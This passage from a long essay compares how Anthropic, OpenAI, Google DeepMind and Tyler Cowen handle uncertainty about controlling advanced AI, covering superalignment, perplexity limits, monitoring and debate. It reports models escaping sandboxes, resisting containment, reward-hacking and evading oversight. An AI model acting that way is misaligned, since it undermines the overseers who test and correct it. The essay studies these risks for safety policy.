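On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He estimated a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade, and said that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Veiga describes him as one of two former Anthropic safety researchers who went public that week, but according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), he had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. He therefore knew a lot about how quickly the companies were moving, but perhaps less about how well alignment research was going.

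Two people who work on alignment at Anthropic then supported much of what Coxon had said. Hubinger put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, although he considered the risk from current models low and was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, named commercial pressure as one reason developers keep going. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports both remarks. Anthropic pointed in reply to its safeguards and its support for industry-wide measures. This answers the charge of carelessness, but not Coxon's main objection, which was to the race itself.

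A broader attack came on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, alleges that the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first," has quietly weakened its safety pledges, and lobbies for self-serving regulation. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company." Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week, including Nobel laureates.

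Constantin (2026) points out in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the signatories include Yampolskiy, who thinks complete control is impossible, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The signatories therefore can't share a view of how hard alignment is. Their number shows how widely people distrust the company, but it isn't evidence about whether AI is controllable.

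The charge about safety pledges is largely correct, except for the word "quietly," since Anthropic announced the change in a public post and gave its reasons. Constantin also reports the organizers' claim that the company lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Anthropic has also backed some legislation and released, alongside an essay by Amodei, its own proposal for testing the most capable models.

The most serious charge against Anthropic is that it is racing. Since 2023, it has argued in its defense that it can't study the most dangerous properties of AI without building systems that might have them. In 2026, it added that stopping alone would leave the field to its competitors. Whether the second argument works depends on whether catastrophe is more likely if Anthropic stops or if it continues. Suppose the chance is 20 percent if Anthropic stops and its rivals continue. Anthropic should stay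 in the race if its research and influence would cut that to 19 percent, even if its staff are frightened, but it should leave if its presence makes everyone else hurry and raises the chance to 21 percent.

Alignment experiments can't measure that difference. Anthropic would have to study how its releases affect its rivals' schedules, how many of them adopt its safety methods, and what governments would do if a leading company stopped. In February it offered some evidence, noting that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its first one. In the same announcement, it conceded that it had mostly failed to build the agreement about the risks that it had hoped for.

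Anthropic's record on the fifth mark is therefore mixed. Its testing, its disclosures and the safeguards it applied in doubtful cases are consistent with uncertainty about its present models. Its conduct is consistent with uncertainty about long-run control only if continuing to compete in AI development makes a catastrophe less likely, and the company has published much less evidence for that than for its claims about Claude.

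## OpenAI: from a four-year research promise to proposed limits on superintelligence

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team to solve "superalignment," its name for the problem of getting AI much smarter than people to do what people intend. In *Introducing Superalignment*, Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment research, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, admitted that they had no way to steer or control a superintelligence. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) depends on human judgment, which becomes unreliable once a system is much smarter than the people judging it. Leike and Sutskever gave themselves four years to solve the core technical problems, and OpenAI promised them 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then.

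### A promise with a deadline

This was optimistic agnosticism in Ferrari and Incurvati's terms, because OpenAI had no answer but expected research to produce one. It was also optimistic in the everyday sense, since OpenAI was betting that a solution existed. Leike and Sutskever conceded, however, that success wasn't guaranteed.

OpenAI's four-year deadline, which falls in July 2027, made this position unusually easy to check. Most people who say that research will settle a question give no date, so there is no point at which they can be said to have failed. Leike and Sutskever also said they would count the problem as solved only if they could convince other researchers in machine learning and safety. They were vaguer about failure, saying only that they hoped their findings would then help people plan.

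OpenAI intended to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on a huge scale. This required a way to train the AI on tasks that people can't grade, and ways to check the result, such as searching its internals for problems. OpenAI would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether the checks detected them. The plan replaces the problem of controlling a superintelligence with the easier one of trusting an AI researcher of roughly human ability, but people would still have to judge whether the AI's proposals would work on systems nobody had built yet.

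The team's best-known study was *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023). People supervising a superintelligence would be weaker than the system they were training, so the researchers put a small model in the people's place. They had a model about as capable as GPT-2, from 2019, label examples of a task, mistakes included, and trained the far stronger GPT-4 on those labels. Then they calculated how much of the gap between the two models GPT-4 had recovered:

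recovered share = (GPT-4 trained on weak labels − weak supervisor) / (GPT-4 trained on correct labels − weak supervisor).

For example, if the supervisor scores 60 percent, and GPT-4 scores 90 percent when trained on correct labels but 84 percent when trained on the supervisor's labels, GPT-4 has recovered 24 of the 30 points, or 80 percent of the gap. The researchers got close to that on language tasks with a method that encouraged GPT-4 to keep its own answer when it was confident and the supervisor's label differed. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, ordinary training recovered only about 10 percent. A good result mattered most on this task because RLHF depends on such predictions.

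The study showed that a strong model can do more than copy a weak supervisor, but it left open whether this extends to superintelligence. GPT-4 had learned from text by people who could do these tasks well, and nobody has written text at a superintelligence's level. A superintelligence might also become very good at predicting what its supervisors would say, including their errors. Finally, the experiment didn't test a model that was trying to deceive anyone.

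### "No proven playbook"

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, ten months into the four-year effort, and OpenAI moved the rest of the team into its other research groups. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised 20 percent and had repeatedly turned down requests for processors.

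The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's computing power then grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2 percent of the total.

Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, answered that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching artificial general intelligence, and that experience with real systems would help show the way. This is surely true, but it doesn't answer Leike's complaint that the company wasn't giving safety research the resources it needed. The lack of a playbook is a reason to provide more of them. Altman and Brockman also gave no date or expected result, which made their position harder to check than the one OpenAI took in 2023. OpenAI had moved from optimistic agnosticism toward the hesitant kind.

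OpenAI's later documents described an approach instead of setting a deadline. *How we think about safety and alignment* said the company was cautious about assuming "alignment by default" and that lessons from earlier models were "useful but not definitive" for later ones. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expected the behavior of AI systems to become harder to predict, and wrote that OpenAI embraces this uncertainty by advancing carefully, releasing systems step by step and learning from how they interact with the world. He traced the approach to GPT-2, which OpenAI had been nervous about releasing, and said the worry turned out to be misplaced.

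One false alarm is weak evidence for a general policy. Learning from releases works when mistakes are visible and people can undo them, so it is a poor way to find out whether a loss of control is possible. The worst incidents of 2026 also happened inside OpenAI, while it was testing models it had not yet released. Altman allowed for some of this in the same essay, where he expected that OpenAI and others would at times have to solve serious alignment problems "before proceeding further."

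### Limits instead of a solution

Seven months later, on November 30, 2026, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman, Brockman and the company. They called it imperative to keep building smarter AI but wanted to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future, and they asked every leading developer to make the same commitment.

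They proposed two principles. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (quoted in Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*). Developers could loosen these limits as safety methods improved and people became more capable. The second is that a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

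The reasoning behind the limits differs from that of the 2023 plan. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman as warning that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it far exceeds what people can understand. If they are right, people could have lost control even if the Superalignment team had met its goal. That team was looking for a method that would work on a superintelligence, whereas the 2026 proposal would hold superintelligence down to a level that existing methods can handle. The proposal therefore replaces the question of whether people can control a superintelligence with the question of how far AI can exceed people before they can no longer oversee it.

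OpenAI also changed its position on stopping the development of superintelligence. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that preventing superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime," and that even this might not work. By 2026 the company treated never building superintelligence as an acceptable outcome, at least in principle.

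Altman had gone further in a speech to the United Nations Security Council on September 23. He warned that AI might make decisions people could neither understand nor control, and said nobody should train a model without an extremely strong case that people can control it, according to *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼联合国演讲* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. He added that a risk of catastrophe is unacceptable whether people put it at 10 percent, 1 percent or 0.1 percent.

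Under the expected-value rule in the section on the impossibility arguments, a risk of 0.1 percent is too high only if the loss from a failure of control is at least 999 times as great as the benefit of building now. Anyone who accepts that 0.1 percent is too high and keeps building has to believe that the next step carries a lower risk, or that waiting is dangerous too. Someone who doesn't know whether control will work can't claim the risk is that low. OpenAI should therefore be able to produce the "extremely strong case" for each model it trains, which outsiders could then examine.

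A commitment to keep people in control is also no evidence that they can stay in control. A doctor's promise to operate only if the patient will survive reveals a good deal about the doctor's values, but it is no evidence that the operation is safe.

### What perplexity measures

OpenAI proposed measuring the limit by perplexity, which it called its "closest approximation of model IQ." Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist since Sutskever left, had made the case for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He thinks that much of modern AI comes from the simple process of training a model to predict a very large body of data, and that the quality of the predictions is therefore a good guide to how far AI has advanced.

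A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is small for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 in one place and 0.25 in another, its losses are 0.69 and 1.39, the average is 1.04, and its perplexity is 2.83. The model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens each time.

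According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has tracked this score since at least 2019 and, from GPT-3.5 on, has measured it on internal code that it keeps out of training. The losses below come from that account, and the other columns are calculated from them, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Average (geometric) probability of the correct token |
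|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 0.40 |
| Models that began to resolve open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 0.47 |

A major advantage of basing a limit on perplexity is that developers can forecast it. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes predicting the model's final loss from smaller models trained with at most about a ten-thousandth of the computing power. A company could therefore estimate the final loss before a training run, and could stop the run if the loss fell to an agreed floor.

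But nobody can forecast what a model with a given loss will be able to do. Yudkowsky said that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Regulators could enforce a minimum loss of, say, 0.70 without knowing which abilities it would prevent.

The score also covers only pretraining. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, despite being almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from training after pretraining and from models that reason at length before they answer. A limit set in 2023 just beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed GPT-5.2.

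Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, pressed this objection on December 4. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability, according to The Rupture Brief. Kaplan warned that if developers agreed to cap pretraining alone, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high-scoring outputs, and that this "may be a more dangerous path." His concern is serious because Anthropic's own experiments, described in the previous section, found that a model rewarded for cheating on programming tasks went on to misbehave in other ways.

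Scores are also hard to compare between companies. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a passage of 100 characters, each with a total loss of 22.5. One company's software splits the passage into 25 tokens and the other's into 20. The loss per token is 0.90 for the first and 1.125 for the second, so the first model looks better. Dividing by characters instead of tokens fixes this, since both models then score 0.225. A larger problem remains, because each company tests on its own private code. A neutral body could hold a secret test text, but it would have to keep that text out of every company's training data.

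Perplexity also lacks a useful human reference point, which OpenAI would need because it wants to limit how smart AI becomes *relative to people*. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, found that people did worse than even quite small models from that period. By this measure AI passed people years ago, so perplexity can be used to rank models against each other but not to show how far any of them exceeds a person.

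Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare and misses gains from extended reasoning, and OpenAI wants to use it alongside other tests. He also accepted that publishing the figures would let competitors see where OpenAI stands. Publishing them is therefore better evidence of inquiry than another statement of concern would have been.

### What the proposal leaves open

Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to a developer that didn't. Faisal adds that they give no timetable and don't mention governments, whereas Anthropic's Amodei had published detailed proposals for legislation a few hours earlier.

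The proposal leaves it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Three and a half years earlier, in *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI had said that people around the world should set the bounds democratically, and that "we don't yet know how to design such a mechanism." The company has since had plenty of time to try some mechanisms, and the proposal would have been a good place to report anything it had learned about which ones work.

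Downes, who writes about online learning, calls the two principles "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits." That is a little unfair, because OpenAI does say that passing the first threshold should depend on monitorability, meaning whether developers can reliably track what a model is doing. This is a sensible test, and a company could fail it. *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Pachocki had warned in September that developers might have to slow down because monitoring was becoming less reliable. But without a number, a developer whose monitors miss 2 percent of bad behavior and one whose monitors miss 40 percent could both say they had passed. Downes's complaint will be fair if OpenAI reaches the first threshold before anyone has defined it.

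### Two pauses and a missing team

OpenAI has twice slowed its own work. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in early August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had critical capabilities for cyberattacks. Later that month, OpenAI paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off testing environment, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). The company's response, set out in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, was to secure its research environments, monitor models' written reasoning more widely and do more alignment research.

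In September OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox again, and the company paused the training and testing of its most capable models. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades made after the earlier incident were insufficient.

Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost." A company that had no interest in whether its models were controllable would probably not have paused on those terms. Still, a pause after an escape is weaker evidence of that interest than a pause before one, because any company whose systems had just broken out would face pressure from customers, governments and its own lawyers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman had also said shifting attention to safety was worth the tradeoff to maintain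 confidence in American AI companies. That is a reasonable motive, but the public can have confidence in a company that does not have its models under control.

The incidents are evidence about known methods, because OpenAI found a weakness, strengthened its defenses, and found within weeks that they were still too weak. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models in the first incident ran with reduced safeguards so that testers could see everything the models could do. The escapes are therefore poor evidence of how released products behave. But OpenAI's thresholds rely on the assumption that developers can safely contain a dangerous model while they find out how dangerous it is, and the escapes are good evidence against that assumption.

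It also matters who investigates the risks. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had dismantled its Preparedness team, which it had set up in 2023 to assess severe risks. The team's work was based on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI says in the framework that self-improvement could create "new challenges for human control of AI systems."

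Breaking up a team doesn't necessarily end its work. OpenAI was still applying the framework that month, and its threshold for critical cyber capability was one reason the company slowed Astra. Experts who sit with the people building a model may also notice problems sooner. But a separate team has no product launch to protect, and it can call for a halt without stopping its own project. OpenAI had already closed its Superalignment team in May 2024 and its AGI Readiness team that October, so outsiders have some reason to worry about a third closure. The company could reassure them by saying who now decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and whether that person can halt a training run.

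### Whose agnosticism?

Leike and Sutskever wrote the 2023 announcement, and both left OpenAI within a year. The company remained uncertain about superintelligence, but it had lost the two people whose research had done most to ground that uncertainty. An organization can rely on former employees' research, but it should then say what they found and whether it still agrees.

Current employees don't all share the official view either. Besides the Anthropic founders mentioned earlier, many people at OpenAI and other developers signed "Pacing the Frontier," the July 2026 call for tools to slow AI development. Someone could sign because they expected to need those tools or only because they wanted them available. The number of signatures therefore shows wide support for a precaution, but not how likely the signatories think a disaster is.

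On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others think training should stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

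If Axios is right, a good number of these employees are not agnostic about the current models but hold definite beliefs and disagree about what to do. Both groups could accept the phrase "sufficient safeguards," just as experts who put the risk at 5 and 95 percent could all sign a statement that it is uncertain. The Axios report is limited evidence, since "many" could mean fifty people or a thousand, and worried employees may be more likely to talk to a reporter. OpenAI could settle the matter cheaply by letting an outside body survey its technical staff anonymously and publish the answers by type of work.

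Axios reported the next day, in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI and in many cases should. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favors giving up human free will. Altman supported keeping people in charge, and OpenAI's essay appeared five days later. Altman had already said much the same in early November, as Free Press Journal reported in *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'*, which is evidence against reading the essay as an attack on a rival. The dispute is mostly about whether people *should* keep control, and someone can be certain about that without knowing whether people can.

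### The two positions compared

| Mark | July 2023 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Precise question | Good: can anyone find a method within four years? | Partial: how far can AI exceed people before they lose control? No measure of the distance |
| Evidence that rules something out | Weak at first, better after the weak-to-strong study | Good for current containment and monitoring, weak for superintelligence |
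| Answers to the strongest arguments | Partial: explains why RLHF may fail | Better: accepts that alignment may not be enough |
| What would settle the matter | Good: a date, and outside researchers as judges | Partial: a monitoring test with no pass mark |
| Conduct | Poor: OpenAI reportedly never delivered the promised computing power | Mixed: two costly pauses, and a safety team reportedly dismantled |

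OpenAI knew much more in 2026 than in 2023, including more that was unwelcome, so its agnosticism is better grounded, at least about present systems. However, it is now harder to hold the company to its position. In 2023 OpenAI told the public what it would achieve and by when, so anyone could see that it had abandoned the effort. The 2026 proposal contains a stronger commitment, never to build superintelligence if that means losing human control, but only OpenAI can currently say when that commitment would require it to stop.

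OpenAI could still use its original deadline of July 2027 to report publicly which of the problems Leike and Sutskever listed it has solved, which remain, and whether it still expects to solve the rest. If most remain, the company would have its own evidence for setting the first limit low.

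## Google DeepMind: a safety plan that states its assumptions

In April 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops Google's Gemini models, published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI) from seriously harming humanity. Its illustrative example of AGI is a system at least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The researchers expect the plan to work only under certain assumptions, which they list. Google DeepMind did not lay out a range of scenarios, as Anthropic did, or set itself a deadline, as OpenAI did.

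Google DeepMind's agnosticism is conditional. The company says what should work if its assumptions hold, and withholds judgment about much of what lies beyond them. This position is easier to challenge than a general admission of uncertainty because a critic can attack a specific assumption.

Shah and colleagues adopted this approach because of what they call an evidence dilemma. Learning from staged releases, as OpenAI prefers, is too dangerous when a failure could be catastrophic, but precautions designed before there is much evidence may be useless or harmful. They therefore work on the dangers they can foresee from current trends and put off the more speculative ones.

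### Five assumptions, two of them essential

Three of the five assumptions are precautions. The company makes them to prepare for things that may not happen, so the plan would mostly still work if these assumptions were false.

Shah and colleagues assume, as one precaution, that AI won't stop improving when it matches the best people. In 2024 the strongest chess program had a rating of 3643, while the highest-rated human player in history peaked at 2882. That gap implies that the program would score about 98.8 percent against that player. Shah and colleagues also looked for a principled reason why AI would stop at the human level and found none, though they admit that this evidence is "somewhat anecdotal." If AI does stop at that level, it will be easier to oversee, and Google DeepMind will have developed some methods it didn't need.

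The plan also assumes that nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, and that it could plausibly come by 2030. AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. In a survey the following year, the date was 2047. A 13-year shift in one year is a good reason not to trust any date. The plan therefore favors "anytime" methods, which a company can quickly add to its existing AI training. If AGI is decades away, the plan will have favored these methods over slower theoretical work that might have given stronger guarantees.

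The remaining precaution is to plan for the possibility that AI might speed up AI research. Shah and colleagues use an economic model in which λ measures how much extra research effort helps and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. Progress therefore speeds up if λ/β is greater than 1.

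The best data come from computer chess, where the ratio is about 0.83. With β set to 1 for illustration, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 12.5 percent longer than the last. With a ratio of 1.2, each would take 13 percent less time than the last. If the first doubling took a year, the model would then predict infinite efficiency in under eight years, so something outside the model would have to stop the growth. The chess estimate has a standard error of 0.15, so it doesn't exclude a ratio above 1. Shah and colleagues conclude that runaway progress is plausible, and if it doesn't happen, people will have more time.

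The plan depends much more on the other two assumptions. One is that developers will keep building AI as they do now, through learning and search with ever more computing power. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. An analysis that Shah and colleagues cite found no technical barrier to a 2030 run with 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4. If progress stalls anyway, the plan's failure does no harm, because the dangerous systems won't arrive. But if developers switch to another method, Shah and colleagues write, "we will need to fundamentally reconsider our approach."

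The plan's other essential assumption is continuity, meaning that general ability rises fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, though not necessarily with time. Sudden improvements are compatible with the plan if they are not too large, too frequent or too general. One study predicted a model's average score on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power. Another predicted scores on broad tests across a tenfold increase in computing power and was off by up to 20 points. Individual abilities jump more often, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to above 90 percent. In both of their examples, computing power had grown about tenfold or more.

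This evidence is weaker than it looks for the abilities that matter most. Suppose a dangerous plan has ten steps and a model has the same chance of completing each. If that chance rises from 80 to 99 percent, the model's chance of completing the whole plan rises from 11 to 90 percent. Steady progress on single steps therefore looks like a leap to someone who measures only the whole plan. Shah and colleagues concede that researchers may identify the smooth measure only with hindsight.

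Google DeepMind calls the evidence for continuity "relatively robust" but doesn't give a probability. If there were a 10 percent chance of a new approach to AI and an independent 10 percent chance of a large jump in capabilities, there would be a 19 percent chance that at least one of the plan's assumptions fails. That risk is acceptable for a research program, but not for the only protection against a catastrophe.

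### What a sudden jump would undermine

If an ordinary training run produced a model far more capable than its predecessor at nearly everything, some of Google DeepMind's safeguards would lose their justification.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy for managing severe risks from its models, sets an alert threshold slightly below each dangerous level of ability as an early warning. This gives Google time to prepare only if models improve in small enough steps to land between the threshold and the dangerous level.

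| Safeguard | Why it should work | After a large jump |
|---|---|---|
| Alert thresholds | Models trigger a warning before they become dangerous | Unjustified: the model passes the warning and the danger level together |
| An older, trusted model as monitor | It is only a little weaker than the model it watches | Mostly unjustified |
| Bootstrapping, in which each aligned model helps align the next | Each generation can still judge its successor | Mostly unjustified |
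| Sandboxes and limits on access | A model can't misuse what it can't reach | Weakened: engineers built them for a less capable model |
| Putting off work on superintelligence | Signs of danger will come in time | Unjustified |

Chess ratings show why small steps matter to bootstrapping. The best person is rated 761 points below the best program and can expect to score about 1 percent against it. If the same gap is split into four equal steps, the weaker player at each step can expect about 25 percent. Overseeing an AI differs from playing chess, but a chain of overseers, each only a little behind the next, has a similar advantage over a single overseer who is far behind.

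A mathematical proof that a model will never behave in a certain way would still hold after a jump in capabilities, but Shah and colleagues say such proofs are currently feasible only for small neural networks.

The continuity assumption allows for rapid progress in calendar time if research effort grows just as rapidly. Ten years of progress in a month would still be continuous if a million AI researchers produced it. People would have no time to react, so the plan relies on AI to speed up safety research too. Shah and colleagues expect this to work in the near term because safety and capabilities research share many tasks, such as coding experiments. They say it is hard to predict which will benefit more from AI in the longer term.

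### What the plan covers and what it puts off

The plan mainly covers known methods and their extensions, applied to systems somewhat more capable than people. The main planned line of work is debate, in which two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers and a person judges. For example, even an expert would need a very long time to check a contract of several thousand pages, but could quickly judge a few lines that the opposing model picked out.

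Debate works only if exposing a lie is easier than hiding one. A dishonest model might split a false claim into 100 smaller ones, with a single error that neither model can locate. A judge who can check only one of these claims has a 1 percent chance of finding the error.

Experiments on debate have had mixed results. In one study, it helped judges when skilled people debated but not when GPT-4 replaced them. In another, where the judges had the same information as the debaters, it was not significantly better than asking a weak AI judge directly. Shah and colleagues report these results and still favor debate, largely for its theoretical properties. By showing that debate doesn't yet work reliably, they clearly meet the second mark, evidence that rules something out. They don't say how many more disappointing results would change their minds.

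The plan is more explicit about the limits of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. In the two kinds it describes, a developer argues either that a model is too weak to cause severe harm or that safeguards would stop it even if it tried. The plan says that these arguments "will likely prove insufficient for highly capable AI systems," and that the possible replacements need much more research. Outsiders can therefore watch for a specific failure, which would occur if models became too capable for both arguments before anyone had a third. But the chapter on safety cases doesn't say that the company would then stop, so the plan only partly meets the fourth mark, saying what would settle the matter.

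Shah and colleagues put off several harder problems. One is goal drift, in which a model learns so much while in use that its goals change. In 2025 they judged that this danger wasn't near because models were too poor at this kind of learning, but said researchers should keep monitoring the ability. They also put off superintelligence, because nobody knows what new abilities it would have. They expect AI systems to do most of the necessary research, and they note that this requires aligned AI. Safeguards that merely stop a misaligned model from causing a disaster can't make it try its best to align its successor.

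The plan also excludes passive loss of control, in which people gradually hand decisions to AI until they no longer run their own affairs. Shah and colleagues consider this a problem to be solved by new norms and institutions, which a developer can't create alone. The plan therefore leaves almost all of long-run controllability to future AI and society. Shah and colleagues do very well on the first mark, precision, because they say this openly and don't present a plan for AGI as a plan for superintelligence.

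### When putting off a question becomes not asking it

A critic could object that a company can put off a question forever. The plan covers the abilities that might emerge over the next several increases in scale. That horizon moves forward as AI advances, so superintelligence can stay just beyond it until very late. Friedman's comparison with a rained-off match is useful here because officials who suspend a match intend to resume it. Shah and colleagues say what should make researchers return to the question of goal drift, but about superintelligence they say only that more evidence will come.

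Waiting is safe only if the research takes less time than the warning allows. Suppose defenses against superintelligence need four years of research and the company has three years of warning. It will finish a year late. If AI then makes AI development ten times as fast, the three years shrink to less than four months, and safety research has to become more than 13 times as fast to finish in time.

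The best reply is that research has to start from workable assumptions. A defense against unknown abilities may protect against the wrong thing, and defenses are much easier to design once people know how an ability arises. Work on today's models also produces results that others can check. A laboratory that did not begin until it had solved superintelligence would probably learn very little about superintelligence or today's models.

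This reply justifies delaying the design of defenses, but not the question of whether any defense could work. One of the paper's own examples supports this distinction. Manhattan Project scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, and they ruled it out by theoretical analysis because they couldn't find out by trying. The paper's three-paragraph passage on superintelligence doesn't mention the impossibility arguments. On the third mark, answering the strongest arguments, Shah and colleagues do well on continuity, where they discuss several objections, and poorly on long-run control.

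### The record since 2025

The company has since expanded its policy on some questions about control. Version 2.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, from February 2025, already covered deceptive alignment, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. But misalignment remained exploratory until version 3.1, from April 2026, set out a process for handling it. This is evidence against the charge that the company never returns to questions it puts off.

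Version 3.1 added a warning level for models that understand their own situation and can evade basic oversight. A model reaches it when, without further safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control." As with Anthropic's original pledge to pause, doubt is enough to trigger the rule. Google must then periodically assess the risk, and must judge it acceptable before releasing the model or using it internally for high-risk purposes. But these deployment conditions explicitly exclude further development, so the company could train a more capable model in the meantime.

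A member of GovAI's staff reviewed the new version in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* and called the definition of this level "notably vague," because it isn't clear which tests would show that a model had reached it. The reviewer also complained that the framework doesn't specify who can block a release.

Two other provisions weaken the framework. One lets Google wait until a model has reached a dangerous level before choosing specific safeguards, which again assumes there will be time. The other lets it accept security that only matches what other developers apply to similar models, so two companies could each justify weak security by pointing to the other.

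Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) checks one of the 2025 assumptions against the company's own experience. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI is automating some parts of the work with people still involved. It also has a section on the key assumptions behind its assessment of loss of control. Conditional agnosticism needs this kind of follow-up to be more than a disclaimer.

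The company's conduct, the fifth mark, is mixed but mostly consistent with its stated uncertainty. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google at first withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public and restricted access to it. *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that about 90 people who assess Gemini's risks were to leave Google DeepMind and, from September, join the unit that handles public policy and government relations. This decision is harder to judge, because it could make them more independent of the people who build the models, but their new unit has an interest in reassuring governments.

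Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has spoken mostly about urgency and regulation. In July 2026 he called for "urgent action" in the "precious window before AGI arrives" (TechRadar, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*). In October he said that governments had to balance regulating AI against seizing its opportunities (The Irish Times, *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry*, 2026). On December 1 he endorsed remarks by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, and called AI regulation and governance "very important" (Sina, *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险*, 2026).

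These remarks are consistent with the 2025 paper's claim that governance matters at least as much as technical work, but they add little evidence about whether people can control superintelligence. Talk of a window also implies a deadline, yet neither the paper's chapter on safety cases nor the framework commits the company to stop if the window closes before the research is finished.

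## Tyler Cowen: agnosticism from the unpredictability of history

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, doesn't build AI systems, but he reaches a large audience through Marginal Revolution, the economics blog he co-founded. In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, he argued there that "radical agnosticism" is the right response to predictions that AI will destroy humanity. He based his uncertainty on the history of other technologies, whereas the three developers base theirs on experiments with AI or on assumptions about how it will develop. As a commentator, he has a duty to his readers to pose a precise question and reply to the best opponents, but not to run experiments.

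### The argument in eight steps

Cowen begins *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) by saying that most living Americans have never experienced radical technological change. He compares AI with the printing press, which made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible but also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao.

1. When printing and fossil fuels were new, nobody had much idea of the changes they would bring.
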